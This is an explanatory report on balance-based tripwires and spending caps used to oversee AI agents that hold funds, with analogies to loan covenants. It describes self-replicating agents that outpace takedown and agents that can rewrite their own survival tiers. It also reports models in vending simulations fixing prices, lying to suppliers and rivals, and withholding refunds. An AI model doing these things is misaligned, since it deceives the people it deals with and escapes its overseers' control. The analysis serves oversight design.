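# Automatic financial tripwires for AI agents that hold and spend their own funds

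## What is a financial tripwire, and which AI agents already have one?

A financial tripwire is a rule that automatically changes what an AI agent may do when a financial measure crosses a set line. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions to complete a task, such as browsing the web, running code or making payments. The measure is usually the agent's balance, which is the money it controls at a given moment, as counted by whoever applies the rule. Crossing the line might move the agent to a cheaper model, require a person to approve its next payment, or switch it off. Tripwires are appealing because agents can make payments at any hour, faster than anyone could approve them, and a tripwire works without anyone watching.

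Finance has older rules that work the same way, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A covenant is a promise in a loan contract, often to keep a financial ratio above or below a stated level. Contingent capital is bank debt that turns into shares, or loses all its value, when the bank hits a trigger. The trigger variable is the quantity that sets off the consequence when it crosses a line, and slack is the distance between its measured value and that line. A false positive is a trip when nothing is wrong, and a false negative is a failure to trip when something is. Many such rules have a cliff, where a small change in the trigger variable causes a large change in consequences. This gives people a reason to stay on the safe side by whatever means they have. Economists call it bunching when an unusually large number of cases sit just on the safe side. Window dressing is a temporary change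 that makes a balance sheet look better on the day it is measured.

### How an agent comes to hold money

The simplest way to let an agent pay is to give it a card number. A person or company opens and holds the account, and the card issuer approves or declines each charge. An agent cannot easily open its own account, because banks want to know which person they are dealing with.

A cryptocurrency wallet can be set up without giving a name. It is software built around a private key, a long secret number. The payment network accepts any transfer with a valid signature made with that key, whether a person or a program signed it, so a program that can use the key can spend the money. Agents' wallets commonly hold stablecoins such as USDC, which are tokens that an issuer designs to stay at a fixed value, usually one dollar. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that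 nobody can disable such a wallet at the protocol level, though the companies behind the main stablecoins can freeze their own tokens at a given address.

A spending rule binds an agent firmly only when a separate service holds the key that signs its payments. Some agents generate and hold their own keys, so they can sign payments that their own rules forbid. Others send a request to a separate service, which holds the key and signs if the request satisfies its rules.

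Holding money is also different from living on it. Most agents spend what a person supplies, and stop when that person stops paying. Qu and colleagues set out a path from there to an agent that no longer needs a sponsor, in four levels. At Level 1 the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but the sponsor provides the accounts, the computing power and the means of payment, so ending the process or revoking the credentials ends the agent. At Level 2 the agent holds and spends funds itself, and its expected revenue covers its running costs. The break-even condition is

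$$\mathbb{E}[R] \geq I + T + S + F + W$$

where E[R] is the expected revenue over some period, a week for instance, and the right-hand side adds up the costs over the same period: model inference, which is the computing needed to run the AI model (I), outside tools (T), rented servers and storage (S), transaction fees (F), and the waste from failed attempts (W).

Qu and colleagues quote two figures that help illustrate the condition. One agent earned about $200 in a week by publishing more than 2,000 blog posts. Some recent models cost about a dollar an hour to run under favourable settings, or $168 for a week of continuous running. These figures come from different systems, but if the blogging agent ran at that cost, it would clear about $32 before paying for anything else on the list. In April 2026, Qu and colleagues found limited evidence that agents could keep themselves going for long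 in realistic conditions. They cited a 2025 result in which leading agents completed 2.5% of a benchmark's freelance projects, but that result predates much of the recent progress in AI.

The condition concerns how much money an agent gains or loses over time, which its balance at any one moment doesn't show. An agent with $10,000 in its wallet may be losing money every day, and one that breaks even on average can still run out after two bad weeks.

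A Level 2 agent still depends on a particular host, or on an account that somebody had to prove their identity to open, and whoever controls the host can shut the agent down whatever its balance. A balance rule at this level therefore only sets in advance when to use a shutdown power that somebody already has.

At Level 3, the agent can rent new servers, copy its keys and memory to them and keep running, so closing one copy does not close the others. In Qu and colleagues' model of persistence, the line of copies survives when new copies appear faster than copies can be taken down (λ_spawn > λ_takedown). A Level 4 agent can also revise its own code and tactics when platforms change their rules against it. At these levels, a tripwire that relies on one host to shut the agent down loses most of its effect, and one that counts the money in a single wallet may miss some of the copies' funds.

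### Floors, ceilings and spending caps

A tripwire can be a floor, which trips when the agent's balance falls below a set amount, or a ceiling, which trips when the balance rises above one. A spending cap differs because it limits how much the agent may pay out per payment, session or period, whatever its balance.

A cap mainly contains runaway loss. Suppose an agent holds $1,000 and somebody tricks it into paying a fraudster as fast as it can. With only a cap of $50 a day, the agent loses at most $50 on the first day and $350 after a week, and its wallet is empty after 20 days. With only a floor of $400, it can lose $600 in the first minute before payments stop. With both rules, it loses $50 a day until payments stop on the twelfth day, with $400 left.

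The other purpose of a floor is to keep money in reserve, such as the remaining $400, so that the agent can still refund a customer or compensate somebody it has harmed. A floor at zero leaves no reserve and trips only when the agent can no longer pay its bills. How large the reserve should be depends on the harm the agent could do, which may have little to do with the size of its wallet.

A ceiling is meant to catch an agent that is accumulating resources. In the work of Qu and colleagues, for example, an agent reproduces once its capital exceeds a replication budget, which is the cost of renting a new machine and starting a copy on it. An overseer who wanted to prevent this could set a ceiling below that cost. A spending cap doesn't limit how much an agent with an income accumulates, and can even increase it. An agent that earns $200 a day and may spend only $50 accumulates at least $150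 a day.

Ceilings are hard to find in practice. The closest thing to one is among three wallet arrangements that Qu and colleagues describe for agents that copy themselves. Each copy keeps a private wallet, and when its balance passes a set threshold, the agent transfers a fraction of the surplus to a second wallet that it shares with its developer. The transfer is meant to pay the developer, and passing the threshold doesn't change the agent's permissions. Still, the arrangement shows that a rule for transferring a surplus is easy to write. In a simpler arrangement, all copies draw on one wallet, and the developer can restrain them by withdrawing the money.

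### Controls on payments

Companies that sell wallets for agents have mostly chosen spending caps. *Introducing Agentic Wallets* (Reppel and Nickerson, 2026) describes a wallet that Coinbase, the American cryptocurrency exchange, launched in February 2026. The customer limits how much the agent may spend per session and per transaction. The private key stays in a protected part of Coinbase's infrastructure, out of reach of the language model and its prompt, so the limits still apply if an attacker persuades the model to make a reckless payment. Separate screening blocks transfers that look high-risk.

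Reppel and Nickerson list no rule that depends on the agent's balance. A $20 session cap is the same for an agent with $25 as for one with $25,000, and the total it allows in a day depends on how many sessions the agent may start. An agent on a public blockchain normally needs a little of the network's own currency for fees, and without it can't make transactions, even if it holds plenty of other money. This requirement acts as a sort of accidental minimum balance. Coinbase's product removes it on Base, Coinbase's own network, by letting agents trade without those fees so that they can run around the clock. Amazon's AgentCore payments, a comparable service for agents on Amazon's cloud, also relies on spending caps.

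A balance does appear among the conditions in the Agent Economic Sovereignty Protocol, an open-source design that Wang (2026), in *AESP*, sets out. The owner writes one or more policies, and a policy engine compares each payment the agent requests with them before anything reaches the key. A policy can contain eight checks, which the engine runs in a fixed order:

1. the payment is no larger than the limit for a single transaction;
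2. the time is within permitted hours;
3. the recipient is on the approved list;
4. the blockchain is an approved one;
5. the type of operation is an approved one;
6. if the owner wants to review the agent's first payment, there has already been a successful one;
7. the balance after the payment would not be below a stated minimum;
8. the payment fits within the daily, weekly and monthly budgets.

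The seventh sets a minimum balance. If the minimum is 40 USDC and the agent holds 100, a payment of 50 passes this check and leaves 50. A further payment of 20 would leave 30, so it fails. That payment goes to the owner for review unless another policy allows it, and the agent can carry on with everything else. The engine checks the projected balance, so it acts before the money is spent. But it acts only when the agent asks to pay, so it would not respond if the tokens in the wallet lost half their value overnight.

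Two details of Wang's design weaken the floor. First, the engine approves a payment if any one of the owner's policies permits it. If an owner writes a policy with a 40 USDC minimum and later adds one for emergencies with no minimum, the floor no longer applies to payments the emergency policy covers. Wang makes the owner responsible for avoiding this. Second, the limits apply to each type of token separately, with no conversion between them, so a USDC minimum does not account for the agent's other tokens.

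A person must approve any change to the rules. Lowering the minimum balance requires the owner's explicit confirmation, while raising a spending budget requires a fingerprint or face scan, so Wang evidently considers a higher budget the more dangerous change. The guarantee holds only if the agent has no way to reach the signing function except through the policy engine, an assumption Wang states openly. Wang's target is for the checks to block at least 90% of unauthorised payments while stopping or escalating no more than 5% of legitimate ones. Wang has a plan for testing this hypothesis but no result yet.

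OpenAgents' *sovereign agents* combine the two kinds of control. Their budgets limit spending per day and per tick (one turn of the agent's loop) and can set aside a reserve that the agent never spends. When funds fall below set thresholds, the agent enters a low-balance or dormant state, which preserves its identity and memory so it can be revived later.

Most deployed controls, then, are caps, and rules triggered by the balance are rare. Where they do exist, developers have generally written them to make an agent's money last, with oversight as an afterthought or not a purpose at all. (Critics of both kinds have proposed circuit breakers that respond to other signs of trouble.)

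### Conway's Automaton

The existing system closest to a full financial tripwire is Conway Research's *Automaton*, an open-source template for an agent that has to pay for its own computing. It attracted wide attention in February 2026. Christopher (2026), in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, notes that Automaton's components already existed, including wallets for agents and the heartbeat, a timer that regularly wakes an agent to look for work. Conway combined them under one constraint, that the agent must earn enough to keep running.

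On the first run, a setup program generates an Ethereum wallet and gets access to Conway's services. The creator enters a name and a "genesis prompt", the agent's founding instruction, and can add money with a typed command; the example in the documentation adds $5. The agent then works in a loop of thinking, acting and observing the result. It can run code on a Linux machine, register a web domain or send a payment. Conway Cloud, a marketplace for servers and AI models, charges the agent for computing, and a background program checks the agent's credit even while the main loop sleeps.

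The agent's credit balance places it in one of four tiers. In the normal tier, it has full capabilities, a frontier model and a fast heartbeat. When the balance drops far enough, the agent enters the low_compute tier, where the software switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops inessential tasks. At a lower threshold, it enters the critical tier, where it runs minimal inference and puts its remaining effort into finding revenue from any source. At a balance of zero, it enters the dead tier and the loop stops.

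The agent receives its balance and tier at the start of every turn, so its information about both is always roughly up to date. As a safety control, the tiers restrict only how much computing the agent uses and how good a model it runs on. No listed tier calls in a person or takes away the agent's wallet, its access to the machine or its ability to copy itself, and an agent in the critical tier can still send whatever money it has left. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, raised a related but broader objection when the project appeared. By Christopher's account, he thought that agents like these lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI, which is the wrong direction to go in.

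The lines also differ in how hard they are to bypass. The bottom one is enforced from outside, because a supplier that requires payment will not run a machine for an agent with no money. The upper ones depend on the agent's own software, and an automaton can edit its own source code. Conway Research lists the constitution (three built-in laws, the highest of which forbids harming people even at the cost of the agent's survival) and the core laws as protected files, but does not list the code for the survival tiers. It does log every modification and gives the creator the right to audit them all. An agent that rewrote its tiers to stay on the expensive model would run out of money sooner, so leaving that code open does little harm to Conway's purpose, which is only to make the agent economise. It would be a serious weakness for an overseer who wanted the tiers to contain a misbehaving agent,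 since the agent could rewrite them.

### Where the lines fall in other systems

The Automaton documentation sets one threshold at zero and gives no dollar figures for the others. Two other open-source projects have numerical thresholds in their code. *ironclad-schedule 0.9.7* is part of a separate agent runtime whose tiers have almost the same names as Automaton's. *autonomic_core/economic.rs*, from a third project, compares the agent's balance with its estimated monthly spending.

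| | Conway Research | *ironclad-schedule 0.9.7* | *autonomic_core/economic.rs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full capability | normal, no figure | high from $5; normal from $0.50 | sovereign, above 2 months' spending |
| Economising | low_compute, no figure | low compute from $0.10 | conserving, 1 to 2 months |
| Last resort | critical, no figure | critical below $0.10 | hustle, under 1 month |
| Stopped | dead at zero | dead after about an hour below zero | hibernate at zero or below |

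The bottom row explains the confusion over whether these agents stop immediately or get an hour's grace. Conway Research and Christopher both describe Automaton as stopping when its balance reaches zero, and neither mentions a grace period. The one-hour condition is in the ironclad code, where an agent with a balance of exactly zero still only has "critical" status.

Even there, the final tier does not work as intended. The function that determines the tier on each heartbeat always records the time spent below zero as zero hours, so the one-hour condition is never met and the code produces a false negative. The developers note in a comment beside their tests that the dead tier is unreachable by this route. The program can also produce a false positive. If it fails to read the wallet, for example because of a network fault, it treats the balance as zero and puts a well-funded agent into the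 critical tier until a later reading succeeds. The balance that sets the tier also leaves out money that the agent has lent to earn interest, which the program reads separately to record the interest.

The scheduler in *ironclad-schedule 0.9.7* responds mildly to a low balance. In the low-compute and critical tiers, it doubles the interval between heartbeats each time, up to five minutes, so an agent that woke every minute would wake after two minutes, then four, then five. The original interval returns once the balance recovers.

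A threshold set in months of spending accounts for how fast an agent spends, which a threshold in dollars does not. Forty dollars lasts four months for an agent that spends $10 a month, but less than two weeks for one that spends $100. The drawback is that the rule depends on an estimate of spending. An agent with no estimated spending has an infinite ratio of balance to spending in *autonomic_core/economic.rs*, and a new agent starts in that position, with ten credits and full autonomy. The code also uses hysteresis, as thermostats do, to prevent flapping, in which an agent whose balance hovers around a threshold switches rapidly back and forth. It tightens the restrictions when a severity score reaches 0.7 and relaxes them only when the score has fallen to 0.3, with at least 30 seconds in between.

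*Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026) describes a research design with the firmest enforcement of a floor. A blockchain program charges a fee for every cycle the agent runs, takes it from an account the program owns, and rejects the cycle if the account is below a "survival floor". The agent does not authorise the fee and cannot decline it. Because the check runs on the blockchain, editing the agent's code would not bypass it. So far the design covers only spending and gives the agent no way to earn.

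*AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, from the company build or die, describes agents that each start with a deposit, spend it on computing and fees, sell services for small payments, and are terminated when their working balance falls to zero. The company knows of no other agent platform that shows such survival measures directly, and thinks most hide them behind subscription billing. It has an interest in calling its product unique, but its remark fits the general picture that balance rules are unusual.

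### How much money there is, and who owns it

The best available number for the scale of agent payments comes from x402, a protocol for payments between machines. It is named after the web status code 402, "payment required". A server responds to a request with a price, and the program that made the request pays and receives what it asked for. Reppel and Nickerson put the total at more than 50 million transactions by February 2026. This is Coinbase's own figure, and it doesn't show how much money moved, how many agents were involved, or how many payments came from agents spending their own earnings rather than money from a customer's account.

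There is little evidence about agents like Automaton. Christopher wrote in the same month that nobody had yet verified whether Conway Cloud delivered at any meaningful scale. In *Surviving as an AI Agent*, someone posting as Fortune Cat claims to be an agent that had run on Conway Cloud for more than 230 hours and had about $7.61 in credits. This is a single case from a weak source, but the amount is consistent with the $5 in Conway's own example and the ten-cent thresholds in the ironclad code. With balances this small, a floor cannot reserve much money to pay for harm.

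The money in an AI agent's wallet belongs to a human or company, because the law does not generally treat an AI system as a person that can hold property. The owner is ordinarily whoever deployed and funded the agent, subject to any contract with the wallet provider or the host. Wang's protocol has an explicit owner, who signs a certificate for each agent, sets its policies and can freeze it at any time. Coinbase's product at least has a customer with an account. In both cases, a tripwire restricts how an agent uses someone else's money, and the owner can usually undo a trip by adding money.

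Ownership is harder to settle when an agent earns its own income after its creator has left it to run on its own. Qu and colleagues call this "launch-and-detach". In the version where every copy keeps an independent wallet, the developer neither controls the money nor benefits from it. A court might still trace the funds to the person who launched the first copy, but its ruling would not affect the money unless the court could also obtain the key or persuade a stablecoin issuer to freeze the tokens.

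## What can a balance tell an overseer about an agent?

A tripwire works as a diagnostic test. An overseer usually can't see whether an agent is misbehaving, that is, doing something the overseer would want to stop, so the overseer checks the agent's balance and treats crossing a threshold as a sign of trouble. How good the test is depends on its true positive rate, which is the share of misbehaving agents that trip the wire, and its false positive rate, which is the share of well-behaved agents that trip it.

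### How many trips are true

Suppose an overseer watches 1,000 agents, of which 10 are misbehaving. The wire trips for 70% of those 10 and for 5% of the other 990. That makes 7 true trips and about 50 false ones, so only about one trip in eight is true, and three misbehaving agents carry on unnoticed. False trips dominate because well-behaved agents outnumber the others by 99 to 1. Changing one number at a time gives quite different results:

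| Misbehaving, per 1,000 | True positive rate | False positive rate | True trips | False trips | Share of trips that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 5% | 7 | 49.5 | 12% |
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 0.7 | 50 | 1.4% |
| 100 | 70% | 5% | 70 | 45 | 61% |
| 10 | 100% | 5% | 10 | 49.5 | 17% |
| 10 | 70% | 0.5% | 7 | 5 | 59% |
| 10 | 5% | 5% | 0.5 | 49.5 | 1% |

When misbehaviour is rare, the false positive rate matters most. Catching every misbehaving agent raises the share of trips caused by misbehaviour only from 12% to 17%, while cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises it to 59%. In the bottom row, the balance is unrelated to behaviour, so the overseer would do as well by picking agents at random.

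The frequency of checks matters too. If a well-behaved agent has a 5% chance of setting off the tripwire in any one month, and the months are independent, it has a 46% chance of setting it off at least once in a year.

Whether the tripwire is worth having depends on what its errors cost. If each false trip takes $20 of somebody's time, the false trips in the first row cost $990, and the tripwire pays for itself only if the seven true trips prevent more than about $141 of harm each. An agent with only $7.61, like the one that posts as Fortune Cat, can't lose that much from its own wallet. For agents with so little money, the savings would have to come from preventing harm to other people.

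### Where to put the line

Griffin, Nini and Smith (2023), in *Losing Control?*, work out the best line for a loan covenant, and the same reasoning applies to a floor on an agent's balance. Let ρ be the share of agents that misbehave, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. For a floor at t, let F_M(t) be the share of misbehaving agents with balances below t, and F_H(t) the same share for honest ones. The expected cost of errors per agent is then

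$$(1-\rho)\,F_H(t)\,C_{FP} + \rho\,[1-F_M(t)]\,C_{FN}$$

Raising the floor a little trips a few more agents of both kinds. This is worth doing as long as the harm it prevents exceeds the cost of the extra false trips. Setting the derivative to zero gives the point where the two are equal:

$$\frac{f_M(t^*)}{f_H(t^*)} = \frac{1-\rho}{\rho}\cdot\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}}$$

Here f_M and f_H are the densities of F_M and F_H. The left side is how much more common a balance of exactly t* is among misbehaving agents than among honest ones. The right side is the required ratio, which is higher when misbehaviour is rarer or false trips do more harm. A higher required ratio lowers the floor. The same condition applies to a ceiling, except that agents with balances above t* trip it.

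Suppose that both groups' balances follow bell curves of equal width on some suitable scale. The worked example's rates of 70% and 5% then imply that the two averages are about 2.2 standard deviations apart, which is a large gap. If 1% of agents misbehave, the example's floor is the best one when a miss is about 29 times as bad as a false trip. If a miss is 100 times as bad, the best floor is higher. It catches 86% of misbehaving agents and trips 14% of honest ones, and only one trip in 17 is true. If a miss is 10 times as bad, the best floor is lower. It catches 51% and trips 1.6%, and about one trip in four is true. A low share of true trips therefore doesn't show that the floor is in the wrong place.

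All of this assumes that low balances are more typical of misbehaving agents than of honest ones. If both groups have the same distribution of balances, the ratio is 1 everywhere, and no floor beats the better of two simpler options, tripping every agent or tripping none. If misbehaving agents tend to have higher balances, a floor trips honest agents more often than misbehaving ones.

### What lenders found

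Lenders have decades of experience with this trade-off. When a borrower breaches a covenant, the lender may stop lending and demand repayment, but it usually examines the borrower first, then either waives the breach or renegotiates the loan. Griffin, Nini and Smith used these decisions to judge whether each breach was a true alarm. They counted a breach as a true positive if the lender raised the interest rate, reduced the amount it would lend, required repayment, or forced the firm to sell assets or raise capital, and as a false positive if the lender merely waived it. A firm that breached nothing but filed for bankruptcy within a year was a false negative.

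The paper, which Nini lists as forthcoming in the *Journal of Finance*, tries to explain why breaches had become so rare. The share of American public companies reporting one was 11.8% in 1997, peaked at 18.5% in 2001 and was down to 5.3% in 2019. The paper's headline figure is a fall of roughly 70% between 1997 and 2019, but that matches the fall from the 2001 peak, and the fall from 1997 is nearer 55%. Griffin and colleagues found no increase in bunching near the thresholds, so the decline doesn't seem to come from companies manipulating their accounts more skilfully.

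They then looked at new breaches by firms with detailed loan data. The bottom row of this table follows from the three above it:

| | 1997–2003 | 2004–2011 | 2012–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with a new breach, per year | 8.9% | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Firms in distress | 5.4% | 2.9% | 1.8% |
| True positive rate | 72.3% | 74.8% | 51.5% |
| False positive rate | 5.3% | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| Share of breaches that were true | 44% | 50% | 65% |

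The loan covenants of 1997–2003 had almost the same error rates as the tripwire in the worked example. Yet 44% of covenant breaches correctly signalled distress, while only 12% of the tripwire's alarms correctly signalled misbehaviour, because distress among borrowers was about five times as common as misbehaviour among the hypothetical agents. An overseer who models a tripwire on a covenant therefore can't assume that its alarms will be right as often as a lender's.

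Over the whole period, the drop in false positives accounts for 61% of the decline in breaches, less distress for 25%, and a lower true positive rate for the remaining 14%. In the model, the required ratio on the right side of the equation rises from 3.1 to 30.3, which means lenders became much more willing to miss a distressed borrower to avoid a false alarm. Misses were still expensive, since creditors in a sample of 403 bankruptcies recovered 7 to 11 percentage points less of their money when the firm had not reported a breach in the year before. Part of that gap may come from firms that collapsed too suddenly for any covenant to help.

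The true positive rates depend heavily on how one defines distress for firms that breached nothing. When Griffin and colleagues used a high estimated probability of default instead of an actual bankruptcy, the rate for 1997–2003 dropped from 72.3% to 43.5%. The fall in false positives hardly changed. An overseer of agents would have a similar problem, since nobody investigates agents that never trip a wire, so some of their misbehaviour would never come to light.

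### Stocks and flows

A balance is a stock, an amount at one moment, while income and spending are flows, amounts over a period. Loan covenants can use either. Balance-sheet covenants use stocks, such as net worth or the ratio of debt to assets. Cash-flow covenants include a measure of earnings, usually earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation (EBITDA).

Lenders have moved from balance-sheet covenants towards cash-flow covenants. In an earlier draft of *Losing Control?*, Griffin, Nini and Smith (2019) studied nearly 20,000 loan packages, each a set of loans under one agreement. About two-thirds of the packages had a balance-sheet covenant in 1997, but only a quarter did by 2016. Over the same years, the share of new breaches that lenders waived without consequence fell from almost two-thirds to nearer one-third. Lenders waived 68% of balance-sheet covenant breaches and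 48% of cash-flow covenant breaches. Griffin, Nini and Smith conclude that lenders dropped balance-sheet measures because they gave more false positives.

The 2023 version supports the move to flows, but finds that it explains much less of the fall in false positives. Loans with only balance-sheet covenants had a false positive rate just half a percentage point higher than other loans, though the share of distressed firms they caught was 13 percentage points lower. The move away from them explains about 0.06 points of the 4.8-point fall in false positives, while borrowers' growth in size explains 2.15. Larger firms have always had looser covenants, and the typical public company grew. The 2019 draft had ruled out changes in the mix of borrowers as an explanation.

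In *Discussion*, a response to the earlier draft, Chodorow-Reich (2021) raised the other possibility that lenders were chasing higher returns or had become more tolerant of risk. The later version accepts some of this. Part of the loosening after 2012 remains unexplained, and it came when interest rates were low and credit was plentiful.

A tripwire on an agent's balance is most like a balance-sheet covenant in a loan, which tests what the borrower has at a given time. Suppose two agents each hold $100, but one has held about that much all month and the other had $400 a week ago. A $50 floor wouldn't trip for either agent, but a rule against losing more than $200 in a week would trip for the second. Floors therefore tend to respond late, a common complaint about bank capital triggers too. A rule based on losses can trip falsely, because an agent that buys a month's inventory in one day looks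 as though it has lost the money. Counting the inventory at its purchase price fixes this, provided that somebody will pay that much for it.

An overseer could use several measures at once, but lenders' experience suggests that adding measures soon raises the false positive rate more than the true positive rate. In the 2019 draft, packages with one covenant had an expected true positive rate of 63% and a false positive rate of 31%. The rates were 73% and 33% with two covenants, and 80% and 47% with three.

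A financial measure can detect distress because distress is a financial condition. Misbehaviour needn't be financial, so whether it shows up in an agent's balance has to be tested. The best evidence comes from AI agents running small shops, some real and some simulated.

### Honest agents that lose money

In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worked with Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, to let an agent run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers by message. Its instructions, which Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, set a kind of floor by stating that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0.

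The shop lost money, mostly because Claudius was too obliging. An employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others wanted one too, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes cost. The shop's value fell most steeply when Claudius bought a large batch of cubes to sell at a loss. Claudius also gave discount codes to customers who argued, gave some goods away, and passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15. Anthropic guessed that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

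A floor set well above zero could have caught this. That trip would be a true positive for an owner who wants to stop losses, but a false positive for an overseer looking for dishonest or dangerous behaviour. The balance would look the same if a thief had been draining the account.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports that loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, and that the business had opened in New York and London. Claudius now ran on newer models, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and had to research prices and delivery times before quoting them. These changes made the agent more competent, which is enough to explain the better results without any change in its honesty.

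Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. After that, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Refunds reduce the balance whether or not the customer deserves them, so a balance floor trips sooner for an agent that pays refunds than for one that ignores complaints.

### Agents that profit from dishonesty

Vending-Bench is Andon Labs' simulated version of the same business. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the current edition scores each model by its money balance after a simulated year, averaged over five runs. A balance tripwire would monitor the same quantity. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* reports that an agent starts with $500, pays a fee of $2 a day and goes bankrupt after missing ten days of payments. An agent that did nothing and had no other costs could pay the fee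 for 250 days.

In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 ended with just over $8,000 on average, and Gemini 3 Pro with just under $5,500. In Arena mode, where several agents run competing machines at the same location, Opus 4.6 also formed a cartel to fix prices.

The clearest case came in July 2026, when Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 competed in the Arena. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Reece (2026), quoting TechCrunch's account, reports that Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14. Each bottle Sol sold at that price added 64 cents to its balance after the cost of the drink. An honest sale at $2.14 would have added the same amount, so the balance alone could not show an overseer that Sol had misled its competitors.

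Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). It also broke the most agreements, 11 compared with two for Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechFeed, citing TechCrunch. After abandoning a deal with Kimi K3, it kept quiet for a week while Kimi lost ground to cheaper rivals. It falsely told suppliers that it had better offers elsewhere, and it ignored complaints that called for refunds. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) attributes the win to the lying and deal-breaking, though nobody seems to have measured what Opus 5 would have earned by acting honestly.

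Other models fit the same pattern. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote, and that it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business simulations. By contrast, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 did not deceive in the ways earlier Claude models had and formed fewer cartels, but it also made less money than its predecessor.

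An agent can also win honestly. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena with clean tactics, while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and refused refunds. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) takes this account from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who had an obvious interest in telling it but was citing Andon Labs' results.

These results come from a handful of models in one kind of simulated business, under instructions that stress profit, so they can't show how often real agents cheat. Anthropic had rated Opus 5 the least deceptive of its recent models in its own tests, and a model may behave differently when it believes it is in a simulation. Petersson of Andon Labs replies, according to TechFeed, that nobody has established that models can reliably tell a simulation from the real thing. But because cheating can pay, some of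 the agents an overseer would most want to stop will be among the richest, and a tripwire set at a minimum balance will never stop them.

A ceiling on the balance would not separate dishonest agents from honest ones either. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in a year in the version without rivals. A $10,000 ceiling would have stopped Opus 5 in an average run, but it would also stop an honest trader using that strategy long before the year ended.

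### Which harms reach the balance

A balance changes only when money enters or leaves the wallet, or when the tokens in it change in value, so the harm it shows best is loss of the agent's own funds. A floor on the balance can respond when a fraudster tricks the agent into paying, when a fault makes it buy the same thing repeatedly, or when it sells below cost. These are all real losses, but the floor can't distinguish them from one another or from an ordinary bad month.

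A balance reflects harm to other people only if the harm changes what the agent receives or pays. Lying to suppliers, fixing prices and withholding refunds all push the balance up, as good trading does. The balance also omits money that never reaches the agent. For a time, Claudius told customers to pay into an account that it had made up. If customers had done so, an overseer watching only the shop's balance would have seen what looked like a slow day.

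An agent's balance does not reflect its promises until payment is due. In the second phase of Project Vend, an employee proposed that the shop agree in advance on a January price for a large quantity of onions. The chief executive agent drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price moved. If onions had risen to $0.80, the shop would have owed $60. American law has banned onion futures since 1958, so the deal would have been illegal from the start, but the balance would not have changed until January. The agents dropped the plan because another employee knew about the law. Harms that involve no payment, such as leaking a customer's private messages, may never affect the balance.

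In the worked example, suppose thieves are draining the wallets of three of the ten misbehaving agents, and the other seven are making money by cheating. A floor that catches all three but also trips 5% of the honest agents has a true positive rate of 30%. It produces about 50 false trips, so fewer than 6% of trips are true. Raising the floor would trip more honest agents with low balances long before it caught any of the seven cheating agents.

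## Do borrowers manage their accounts to avoid breaching loan covenants?

Companies close to a covenant's limit rarely breach it, and some avoid a breach by adjusting their accounts. It is hard to establish how many do this, because a company can also stay within the limit by borrowing less or spending more carefully, which is what its lender wants.

### How a covenant works

Suppose a company owes $40 million and has promised to keep its debt at or below four times its EBITDA. On each test date, often the end of a quarter, it calculates the ratio and reports it to the lender. If its EBITDA over the past year was $12.5 million, the ratio is 3.2, which leaves slack of 0.8, or 20% of the limit. If EBITDA then falls to $9.5 million, the ratio rises to 4.2 and the company breaches the covenant, even if it has made every payment on time.

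A lender gains the same rights to demand repayment and refuse further credit whether the company misses the limit by a little or a lot. Lenders rarely demand the money back, but the threat gives them bargaining power. As Bird, Ertan and colleagues explain in *Lender Forbearance* (2022), a borrower in breach typically pays a fee for a waiver, accepts a higher interest rate or renegotiates the loan. A waiver excuses the breach temporarily, whereas an amendment can change the limit for the rest of the loan. When several lenders share a loan, one of them, the lead arranger, monitors the borrower and has some discretion over whether to tell the others about a breach. If it tells them, they vote on what to do.

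### What a breach costs the borrower

Companies in breach are often doing badly, and might have cut back without any pressure from a lender. To separate the effect of a breach from that of poor performance, *How Does Financing Impact Investment?* (Chava and Roberts, 2008) used a regression discontinuity design, comparing companies just on either side of a covenant's limit. If a covenant requires a net worth of $1 billion, a company with $0.95 billion should differ little from one with $1.05 billion, except that it is in breach. The paper covered American companies between 1994 and 2005 whose loans had covenants on net worth or on the current ratio, which is current assets, such as cash and inventory, divided by what the company must pay within a year.

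After a breach, quarterly investment fell by about 1% of the company's capital, a 13% drop from its earlier level. The fall was concentrated in companies whose lenders had more reason to worry about how managers would use the money. Companies new to their lender cut investment by 1.7% of capital, compared with 0.2% for long-standing customers. The cut was 2.3% for companies with a single lender and 0.3% for those borrowing from a large group of lenders.

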